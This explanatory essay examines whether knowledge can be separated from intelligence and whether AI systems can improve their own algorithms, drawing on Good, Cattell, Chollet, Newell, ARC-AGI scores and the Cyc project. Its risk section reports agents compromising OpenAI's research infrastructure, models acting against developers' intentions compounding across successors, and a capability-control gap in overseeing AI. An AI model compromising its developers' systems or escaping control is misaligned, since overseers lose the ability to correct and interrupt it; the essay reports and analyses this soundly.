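# Whether knowledge can be separated from intelligence, and whether a system can improve its own algorithms by analysing what it knows

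## What is being asked, and what do the words mean?

A large library holds more than any person can learn in a lifetime but cannot solve a problem, while a capable person with no library can still work out a great deal, such as why a pump has stopped or whether a bridge will bear a cart. This old contrast now matters in practice because one computer can hold or look up almost everything people have written and can also, to some degree, work things out.

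The first question is whether knowledge can be separated from intelligence, so that more information would make a machine better informed but no more intelligent. The second is whether a machine could study what it knows, including what it knows about its own construction, and use the results to rewrite its algorithms to run more efficiently. Both questions involve turning stored knowledge into a better procedure. Without a way to do that, even a machine with a perfect store of knowledge would only be well informed. But if a machine can use its knowledge to improve its procedures, how much it knows starts to affect how well it can think, and knowledge becomes harder to separate from intelligence.

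The statistician I. J. Good distinguished memory from intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime and that computers of the day could already store as many, but he wrote that the greatest mental achievements "depend on more than memory". He thought a program that beat a grandmaster at ordinary chess with a stored opening trap would have won "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, with Black mirroring White and the bishops on opposite colours. This gives 1,440 starting positions, so memorised openings become nearly useless while the general principles of the game stay the same.

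Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes how AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, learned without studying any human games. It played itself millions of times, and within days it could defeat the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. It did this without other people's knowledge of how to play well, though it still had some knowledge, since it was given the rules and built up a great deal of experience of its own.

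### Knowledge, algorithms and reasoning

Knowledge here means information that a system holds or can look up and use. It may be declarative (the boiling point of water) or procedural (how to do long division). A knowledge base stores that information and can be a database, a set of rules, a collection of documents or the weights of a neural network. An algorithm is a definite series of steps that turns an input into an output. It becomes more efficient when it gives the same answer using less time, memory or data.

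A written algorithm is a piece of procedural knowledge, which is one reason knowledge and intelligence are hard to separate. A calculus textbook contains methods as well as facts, but it cannot carry out those methods.

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and acquire skills, especially in situations the system was not prepared for, though formal definitions differ on how much knowledge to include. Reasoning is narrower. It means computing an answer in several steps from information at hand, rather than recalling it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. Two systems that presumably both had the facts needed to solve it gave different answers. One immediately answered "sugar cube" and then fitted an explanation to each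 line. The other first wrote out intermediate steps, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and settled on a coffee bean.

Recall and reasoning can look identical from the outside. A child who says that seven eights are fifty-six may have added or remembered. The same uncertainty applies to any machine that answers an exam question, because the question may have been in the text it learned from.

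### How a language model stores what it learns

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. During pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment a little more likely next time. This process repeats across billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. A model is called frozen once its weights stop changing.

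The training algorithm adjusts the same set of weights to learn both facts and methods, and nobody separates the two at any point. Predicting the word after "the capital of France is" takes a fact, while predicting the next line of a worked sum takes a method. Experiments are needed to find out whether facts and methods then settle into different parts of the network.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced both kinds of knowledge back to the training text. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They then estimated which of five million training documents had most influenced each answer. The exact test would be to delete a document, retrain the model and compare the answers. That would take too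 much computation, so they used a mathematical approximation of the effect of retraining.

For 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model, and 30% with the larger, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced one mathematical problem tended to influence others of the same type, and the influential documents often demonstrated a procedure, in formulas or in code. So one training process taught the models both facts and methods, and the models use the two differently. This is a good reason to take the distinction seriously, but it is a weak guide to harder reasoning, because the evidence covers only two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, and only a small sample of the training text.

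A working system also stores knowledge outside its model's weights. Developers connect models to external databases of recent facts, which keeps the models up to date without repeating pre-training. They also wrap a model in a scaffold, meaning the code, prompts, tools and memory that let it work as an agent on tasks with many steps. Changes to the software around a model can therefore improve the system's performance even while the model itself stays frozen.

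### Three things that people call self-improvement

A program that finds telephone numbers in a list of a million names by reading from the top reads half a million entries per search on average. It could "improve" in three quite different ways.

- **Learning more facts.** The program adds names to the list. It can now answer questions that it could not answer before, but it is no better at searching. Each search actually takes longer, because there is more to read.
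- **Running the same method faster.** On a chip with twice the speed, the search takes half the time. The program still reads half a million entries.
- **Changing the method.** The program examines its list and finds that the names are in alphabetical order. It can now start in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. About twenty looks are enough for a million names, and doubling the list adds only one more.

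The program changed its search method because of a fact about its own store of knowledge, although nothing in the list had changed. This is a small example of the second question, and it shows that "analysing what it knows" involves more than the phrase suggests. Some part of the program had to look for the pattern, connect alphabetical order with a way of using it, and confirm that the new search returns the same numbers as the old one.

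That last job belongs to an evaluator, which is the test, proof or judge that decides whether a change counts as better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a version of itself, or of its outputs, that is better according to some evaluator. The evaluator is trivial for a telephone list, but it may be the hardest part of the arrangement for a legal argument or a research plan.

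The survey also shows how loosely people use the word. It covers models that revise a draft, models that train on text they generated, and agents that rewrite their own code. These differ in how long a gain lasts. Revising a draft doesn't change the model, but a change to an agent's code lasts, and later changes can build on it.

### What makes improvement recursive

Improvement is recursive when each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one. The telephone program's improvement is not recursive, because learning to halve its list did not make it better at finding further improvements.

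Definitions of recursive self-improvement also vary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Fortune (2026) defines it in much the same way but allows a little human help. Chen and colleagues distinguish "bounded self-refinement", where a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, where the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and nothing outside it stays fixed. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed are about the bounded kind.

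Autonomy and compounding are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse. A system could design its successor without human help and gain less each time, and gains could keep building on one another while people remained involved at every stage.

Most of what a language model can do lies in its weights, so the popular picture of a program opening and editing its own source code is misleading here too. Producing better weights usually means another training run, with new data, many chips and supporting software. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole cycle. In September 2026 agents were doing much of the coding and troubleshooting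 at OpenAI, while people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. At Anthropic, whose model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code by May 2026, human review of that code had become a bottleneck.

So the loop may include a whole laboratory, in which case "self" refers to people, models and machines together. Eryk Salvaggio questions this word in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He argues that models have advanced most on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that this does not show that they are advancing in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. He is right that the inference is weak, but his objection applies most strongly to a loop without people, because researchers in a laboratory can supply the judgement that the models lack.

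### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The idea that such a loop could run away goes back to the same 1965 paper by Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

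Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine secures only the first step. His argument for an explosion also requires that greater intelligence keep yielding better designs without limit. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of capability, the second adds half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before it, but the total gain never reaches two units. If the gains hold steady or grow, the total has no limit. The definition doesn't settle which case is real.

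Good was aware of the gap. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already imagined educating a machine, teaching it "its own construction" and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. But he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case people would have to make do with machines that combined "a modicum of intelligence" with "an immense store", fantastically useful for looking things up and uninspired at nearly everything else. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. That was a bet, and he offered little in support of it. (He also guessed that it would all happen by 1978.)

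### Why the difference matters for catastrophic risk

Good's two outcomes are dangerous in different ways. A machine that only stores more knowledge does harm through the people who consult it. That harm can be grave. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make weapons. But such a machine's stored knowledge changes only when someone adds to it, so developers can test what it reveals, and the results stay roughly valid until the next addition.

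If a system improves its own methods faster than people can check them, last month's test describes a system that no longer exists. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the underlying problem the capability-control gap and write it as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control for the combined capacity of people, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second. They are careful about how little this establishes. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, safeguards may have margin to spare while the gap widens, and a gap that stays constant may already be unsafe.

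The most extreme outcome is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas. Anthropic describes one way recursive improvement could lead to loss of control: today's models rarely act against their developers' intentions, but such cases could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

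OpenAI has already had to interrupt one of these loops. In July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It is reassuring that people could still stop the process, but they stopped it after the compromise. The company has since written that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Some researchers hope, as Fortune reports, that the same loop would produce a breakthrough in safety research, but many safety experts fear that safety would lag behind everything else.

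Others doubt that this is happening. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa sees the growing share of AI-written code as a sign of helpful technology rather than "a great leap". That seems a fair reading of the code figures alone, since they measure the share of code that machines write. A laboratory could automate all of its coding without each model being better than the last at producing its successor.

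## Do definitions of intelligence leave knowledge out?

Suppose an engineer loads an encyclopedia into a machine and changes nothing else. By some definitions of intelligence the machine has become more intelligent, but by others it may even have become less so.

### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that intelligence tests measure two abilities, and he and John Horn developed the idea in the 1960s. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule behind a row of abstract shapes. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up, such as vocabulary, general information and arithmetic.

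Ageing gives a good reason to treat fluid ability and knowledge as different things. Fluid ability usually peaks in early adulthood and then declines, while vocabulary and general knowledge keep growing into late middle age or beyond. If a single ability produced the scores on both kinds of test, those scores should rise and fall together.

But people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the other. The correlation is commonly around 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the tests and the people. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. At 0.6, one score accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the other.

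Cattell explained the overlap with investment theory, which holds that people use their fluid ability to learn, and what they learn becomes crystallised ability. Children with more fluid ability learn more from the same lessons, but equally able children also learn more if their lessons are better. An elderly lawyer may still have knowledge gained through fluid ability that has since declined.

If Cattell was right, knowledge is partly a product of past intelligence, which is why a vocabulary test gives some indication of how well a person reasons. But this inference depends on how the knowledge was acquired. A person has to learn each word, whereas an engineer can copy a dictionary onto a disk. So a test that works well on people may be a poor guide to how well a machine reasons.

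Psychologists later merged this work with John Carroll's into the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes as the dominant framework for human abilities. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow it. On this theory, the encyclopedia would raise the machine's crystallised score without changing its fluid score.

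### Legg and Hutter: only the reward counts

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to any machine, however unlike a person. They defined intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

- **π** is the agent. It is any rule that takes the history so far (observations, rewards and past actions) and picks the next action.
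- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which returns observations and rewards. The sum Σ runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
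- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. An agent therefore gains more from collecting 1% of the reward in the 10-bit environment than from collecting all the reward in the 20-bit one.

The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, and they take the preference for 10 as a sign of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. The dispute matters here because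 the weights determine which knowledge is worth having.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which action earned a reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher because it earns a little reward in almost every environment.

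The formula has no term for where reward comes from, so reward earned through prior knowledge counts the same as reward earned through learning. An agent that starts out knowing how an environment works collects reward from the first move, while a learner loses some to exploration. A builder could raise an agent's score considerably by building in such knowledge, because the weights shrink so fast that a finite list of the simplest environments carries nearly all of the total. Legg and Hutter accept this, and say that even a gigantic lookup table would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. The encyclopedia therefore makes the machine more intelligent exactly to the extent that it increases the machine's reward.

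Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach the value in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build.

### Chollet and Krakauer: knowledge as a cost

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests described below, thinks that measuring performance alone is a mistake. Developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data, and the resulting system may be useless at anything else. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Schematically, each task contributes

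skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far a good solution to the test has to depart from the simplest behaviour that would have done well in training. A test that only repeats the training examples has a difficulty of zero and contributes nothing.

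Two systems might both reach 90% on the same task, one after 10 examples and the other after 10 million. If each example carries one unit of new information and each system starts with built-in knowledge worth 10 units, the fraction's denominator is 20 for the fast learner and 10,000,010 for the slow one. Despite the equal scores, the fast learner comes out about 500,000 times as intelligent on this task.

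If the fast learner's developers had built in 10 million units of knowledge about the task, its denominator would also be 10,000,010 and its advantage would disappear. It would even score lower than the other system, because Chollet also lowers the generalisation difficulty when the starting system already contains much of the answer.

Chollet writes, "High skill is not high intelligence". Under his definition, the encyclopedia barely lowers the machine's measured intelligence on tasks where it is irrelevant. If it is relevant to a task, it does lower that measure, unless the machine learns faster or ends up more skilled.

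This fits one ordinary use of the word. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that schools more often apply the label "gifted" to fast learners than to "walking encyclopedias". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. Chollet would probably not object, since he offers his definition as useful, not as the only true one.

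A harder problem is deciding what counts as knowledge. Chollet separates knowledge about the world, such as the fact that objects don't vanish, from built-in assumptions about how to learn. He discounts the knowledge but treats the learning assumptions as intelligence itself. He admits in a footnote that the border is subjective, because knowledge also helps a system to learn. The brain's machinery for finding its way around a flat surface could be classed as either. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) raises a related difficulty, which is that comparing two agents requires deciding how much an innate structure is worth relative to past experience. Chollet's definition separates knowledge from intelligence only after the border between them has been chosen, and a general method of learning could fall on both sides of it.

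David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly describes intelligence as doing more with less. His phrase leaves open which resource to save. Chollet's formula is about using less information, and he lists computation, time and energy as other resources one might save. Saving one resource can use more of another. For example, storing an answer instead of working it out again saves time but takes up memory.

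### Newell: intelligence as the use of knowledge

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, used knowledge as the standard for judging a system. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed describing an agent by what it knows, what it wants and what it can do, without mentioning how it stores or processes anything. One law then predicts its behaviour: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. People often reason about each other this way. One of Newell's examples is asking somebody who knows that two and two make four why they wrote five.

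An ideal knowledge-level system uses everything it knows to pursue its goals. Real systems only approximate this ideal, since they fail to connect things they know. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) proposes defining general intelligence as the ability to approximate the ideal across a broad enough set of goals and knowledge. By this definition, a system is intelligent to the extent that it uses the knowledge it has.

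A puzzle that Newell discusses shows how large the gap can be. Two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares. There are too many possible layouts to try them all. But each domino covers one black square and one white square, and opposite corners have the same colour, so no layout can work, because 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Anybody who knows what a chessboard looks like and how a domino lies on it has all the knowledge needed, yet most people don't see the answer at once. Newell was interested in how easy the problem becomes under the right representation, and in why nobody knew how to make a program find that representation for itself.

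Under this definition, giving the machine the encyclopedia raises the standard it is measured against. If it never uses the new facts, it falls further short of the ideal than before, and in that sense is less intelligent. A system that knows very little can also score perfectly, which doesn't seem to match what most people mean by "intelligence".

The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because an observer can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the system lacked a fact or failed to use it. Newell attributes knowledge to a system by assuming that it acts rationally, so its behaviour alone can't show which happened. With a language model, researchers can also examine the weights.

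### Hendrycks and colleagues: knowledge as one tenth

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does include knowledge. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, it divides this into ten components worth 10% each. One is general knowledge, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) treats as the direct equivalent of crystallised intelligence. Another is on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems without relying only on learned habits. An encyclopedia could add at most 10 points directly to a system's score, though it might also help with other components, since many tasks draw on several at once.

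OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% in total, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. General knowledge rose only from 8 points to 9, while on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 and mathematics from 4 to 10. GPT-4 therefore already had nearly all the general knowledge the test covered but could do almost none of the reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that knowledge and reasoning can be separated in machines. The evidence is limited because it compares only two models and the knowledge scale stops at what a well-educated adult knows, so GPT-5 may know far more than GPT-4 without this affecting its score.

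Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. By this measure, they held a great deal of knowledge but had no lasting way to add to it themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not accept a search tool as a fix for poor recall. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" because a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another.

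Equal weights are a choice, as they acknowledge, and the total score can be misleading. A system with no long-term memory could score 90% and still be badly impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* goes further and argues that general intelligence means being adequate in all the abilities, so a surplus of knowledge should not make up for a lack of another ability.

### Puzzles that need little knowledge

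If fluid ability is separable, a test that needs almost no stored knowledge ought to isolate it. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) tests to do this. In the first two versions, each task shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that the largest shape moves until it touches a wall.

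Chollet's design rules out anything a person has to learn from a culture, including language, arrows, and concepts such as "cat". The tasks assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It covers the behaviour of objects, the idea that some things act towards goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that, for the second version, the designers dropped any test task that fewer than two people had solved.

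The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the scoring, which compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a human baseline. Exploratory actions count too, so the score measures how much experience a player needed, in keeping with Chollet's definition. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%.

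Scores then rose very quickly. The table combines figures from *ARC-AGI-2* with later ones from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, in its analysis of the 2025 competition and on its *Results* page.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3.0% | not yet launched |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | not yet launched |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
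| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The first figure is effectively zero, because *ARC-AGI-2* treats anything under 5% as noise. The last two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and GPT-6 scored far lower with the standard setup.

### Fluid ability, or knowledge of the task?

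The gains may mean that models have acquired fluid ability. Besides the scores, the evidence includes how GPT-6 Astra played, which is hard to describe as recall. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented as it played. In a separate trial where it could run code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

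There is also evidence that some ARC puzzles don't require much knowledge. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that systems which do all their task-specific learning on the puzzle they are solving can outperform pre-trained models.

The rival explanation is that developers have taught their models how to do this kind of test. Scores have dropped to single digits each time the format changed. In May 2025 o3 solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1 and 3% of ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.6 solved over 90% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3, and in November 2026 a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, still scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 despite 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. If high scores on the grids reflected a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, these models should have done better on unfamiliar games. Once a format is public, developers can make practice material in the same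 style, and GPT-6 came less than two months after GPT-5.6. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train on data very close to a test, and suggest rewording the questions to detect this.

*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) shows that a model can get a near-perfect score on the benchmark's public games by using knowledge that another system wrote down. An agent running on GPT-5.6 won every level of the 25 games and wrote manuals for them. Gemini 3.7 Flash then learned from the manuals and scored 96.42, just above the human baseline of 95.4.

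Neither argument is decisive. The drop between formats could have another cause, since the games require exploration and planning, which the grids did not test. The manuals described the games Gemini then played, whereas ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games. Practice on similar games might still have helped GPT-6 Astra, but it could not have supplied the rules of the unpublished ones.

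A difference between the two test setups complicates both accounts. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. The model and its stored knowledge were the same in both, so the 37-point gap must have come largely from what the model could retain between moves. The test is meant to measure fluid intelligence, but its scores also depend heavily on memory.

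The scoring also leaves out priors, which are half of the denominator in Chollet's fraction. Counting actions measures only the experience a player needs inside a game, while a language model's priors include everything it absorbed in training. A perfect score therefore shows great skill from little new experience, but not how much old experience contributed to it. Krakauer's standard is no easier to apply. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than people, but its run on the adapted setup cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

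The results suggest that the best models can now learn an unfamiliar game of a familiar kind in fewer actions than a typical person, which a store of facts could not do by itself. It is less clear whether they could do the same with an unfamiliar kind of problem. Models' first scores on the next format will be better evidence of that than the scores they eventually reach on this one. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and notes that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

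## Can stored knowledge take the place of reasoning?

Gemini 3.7 Flash played the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost perfectly once it had manuals written by another system. In the 1980s the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that most expert performance likewise depends mainly on giving a program the right knowledge, and that cleverer reasoning would add little.

### The Knowledge Principle

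Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) called this idea the Knowledge Principle in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. They defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution among what looks to an outsider like an immense number of possibilities. Knowledge helps because it rules out most of those possibilities before the search begins.

Their best example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and others at Stanford began in the 1960s to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. The table shows how many structures it still had to consider for a molecule with the formula C20H43N as its builders added each kind of chemical knowledge.

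| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom forms | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

When only one candidate is left, no search is needed. Lenat and Feigenbaum point out that a blind search would need about 43 million processors to match this speed-up, which the builders of Dendral achieved by talking to chemists. The last step is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the resonance rules also require a measurement of the molecule.

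Thousands of "expert systems" followed in the 1970s and 1980s. Mycin advised doctors on infections, and R1 configured computers for the manufacturer DEC. Their reasoning was crude. Mycin started from each possible conclusion and tried every rule that might support it, while R1 started from the facts and applied every rule that fitted. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough for competence at many useful jobs, and that doubling that number would take a program much of the way to the level of the best experts. After that, each new rule helps less because it covers a rarer case.

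Lenat and Feigenbaum also had a mathematical reason to prefer knowledge to faster computers. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks four moves ahead (counting both sides' moves) must consider 35 × 35 × 35 × 35, or about 1.5 million, sequences. To look one move further in the same time, it needs a computer 35 times as fast. But if the program has rules that narrow each choice to six sensible moves, the original computer can look about eight moves ahead, because 6^8 is about 1.7 million. Good rules help more because they reduce the number that is multiplied at every move, while faster hardware only divides the total search time by a constant. They allowed an exception for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess, where a large enough speed-up might be sufficient. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion largely through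 fast search.

Their boldest claim was that intelligence needs no sophisticated, undiscovered method of reasoning. They argued that strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge, which a simple program can apply. This makes the claim very hard to refute, because a program that succeeds through better reasoning also counts as a success for knowledge. Experiments can test the narrower claim that knowledge of a particular field matters more than general methods. Expert systems support this quite well, but mostly for narrow jobs that human experts already knew how to do.

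### Cyc, the large test

Expert systems failed badly outside their own fields. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. A person in an unfamiliar situation falls back on more general knowledge or on an analogy. An engineer with a strange faulty circuit might look for a break as if tracing a leak in a pipe, or switch the circuit off and on. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that an intelligent program needs a huge store of common sense as well as expertise. Lenat's own discovery programs, AM and EURISKO, had also stopped producing new ideas, and he blamed how little knowledge they had started with.

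In 1984 Lenat began to build that store, which he called Cyc. His staff went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and wrote down, in a logical language, what each author had assumed the reader already knew. If an article said that a factory uses up coke to turn ore into metal, they recorded that coke and ore must each be worth less than metal. Lenat (1995) gives more examples, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

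The plan for Cyc had three stages. People would first enter knowledge by hand. Once Cyc had enough knowledge to understand text, it would learn faster by reading. After it had read what humanity knows, it would do its own research. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected learning to speed up as the store grew, because a learner can only understand what is close to something it already knows. So the plan was also a way to get from stored knowledge to self-improvement. They estimated that a useful store would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade, and would contain fewer than a million "frames", each describing one concept.

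Liu estimates in *Cyc* that the project actually took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years to produce 30 million rules, and judges that Cyc never reached intellectual maturity. The second stage never properly began because Cyc could not read ordinary text well enough to learn from it without help.

Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how the Cleveland Clinic used it to find patients for studies. A doctor could type a request for patients with bacteria after a certain heart operation, and Cyc was meant to return their names with the reasoning behind each choice. Lenat later said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used on the clinic's questions were in its store before the project started. That would be good evidence for the value of a broad store of knowledge, but the figure comes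 from Cyc's own builder. Cyc's company published little and never entered the system in public benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell how much its common-sense knowledge contributed.

Cyc's history also suggests that a simple reasoner is not enough. As Cyc stored more facts, it became harder to find the few relevant to a question. By the early 2020s it had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, and its developers had switched off the most general one because the system ran faster without it.

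Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument that a program needs knowledge of the world even to read a simple sentence has held up better. The pen is an enclosure in "the box is in the pen" and a writing tool in "the ink is in the pen", but nothing in the grammar marks the difference. Language models now handle such sentences routinely, using knowledge they acquired by training on text, without anyone writing rules about pens for them. This suggests Lenat was right that machines need a vast amount of everyday knowledge, but wrong that people would have to enter it by hand first.

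### Two objections, and what survives

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, thought the problem was more basic than how knowledge is entered. In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), his reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum, he argued that they had gone from broad intuitions to a detailed design without doing the conceptual work in between. In particular, they had not explained how a program's symbols come to mean anything. Smith held that meaning depends on use and on the user's situation. A human who reads "the bridge is closed today" works out, without noticing, which bridge and which day are meant, but the stored sentence is useless to a system that can't do this.

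Lenat's team dealt with part of this problem by attaching contexts to Cyc's assertions, so that "Ronald Reagan is president" held for the United States in 1985 but not for other times and places. The system still needs a way to find out which context it is in. Smith's argument is a convincing reason to think that a store of knowledge needs an active process to apply it. The argument is less convincing if it means that the system must take part in the world directly, because a program that searches medical records can do useful work with what other people have observed.

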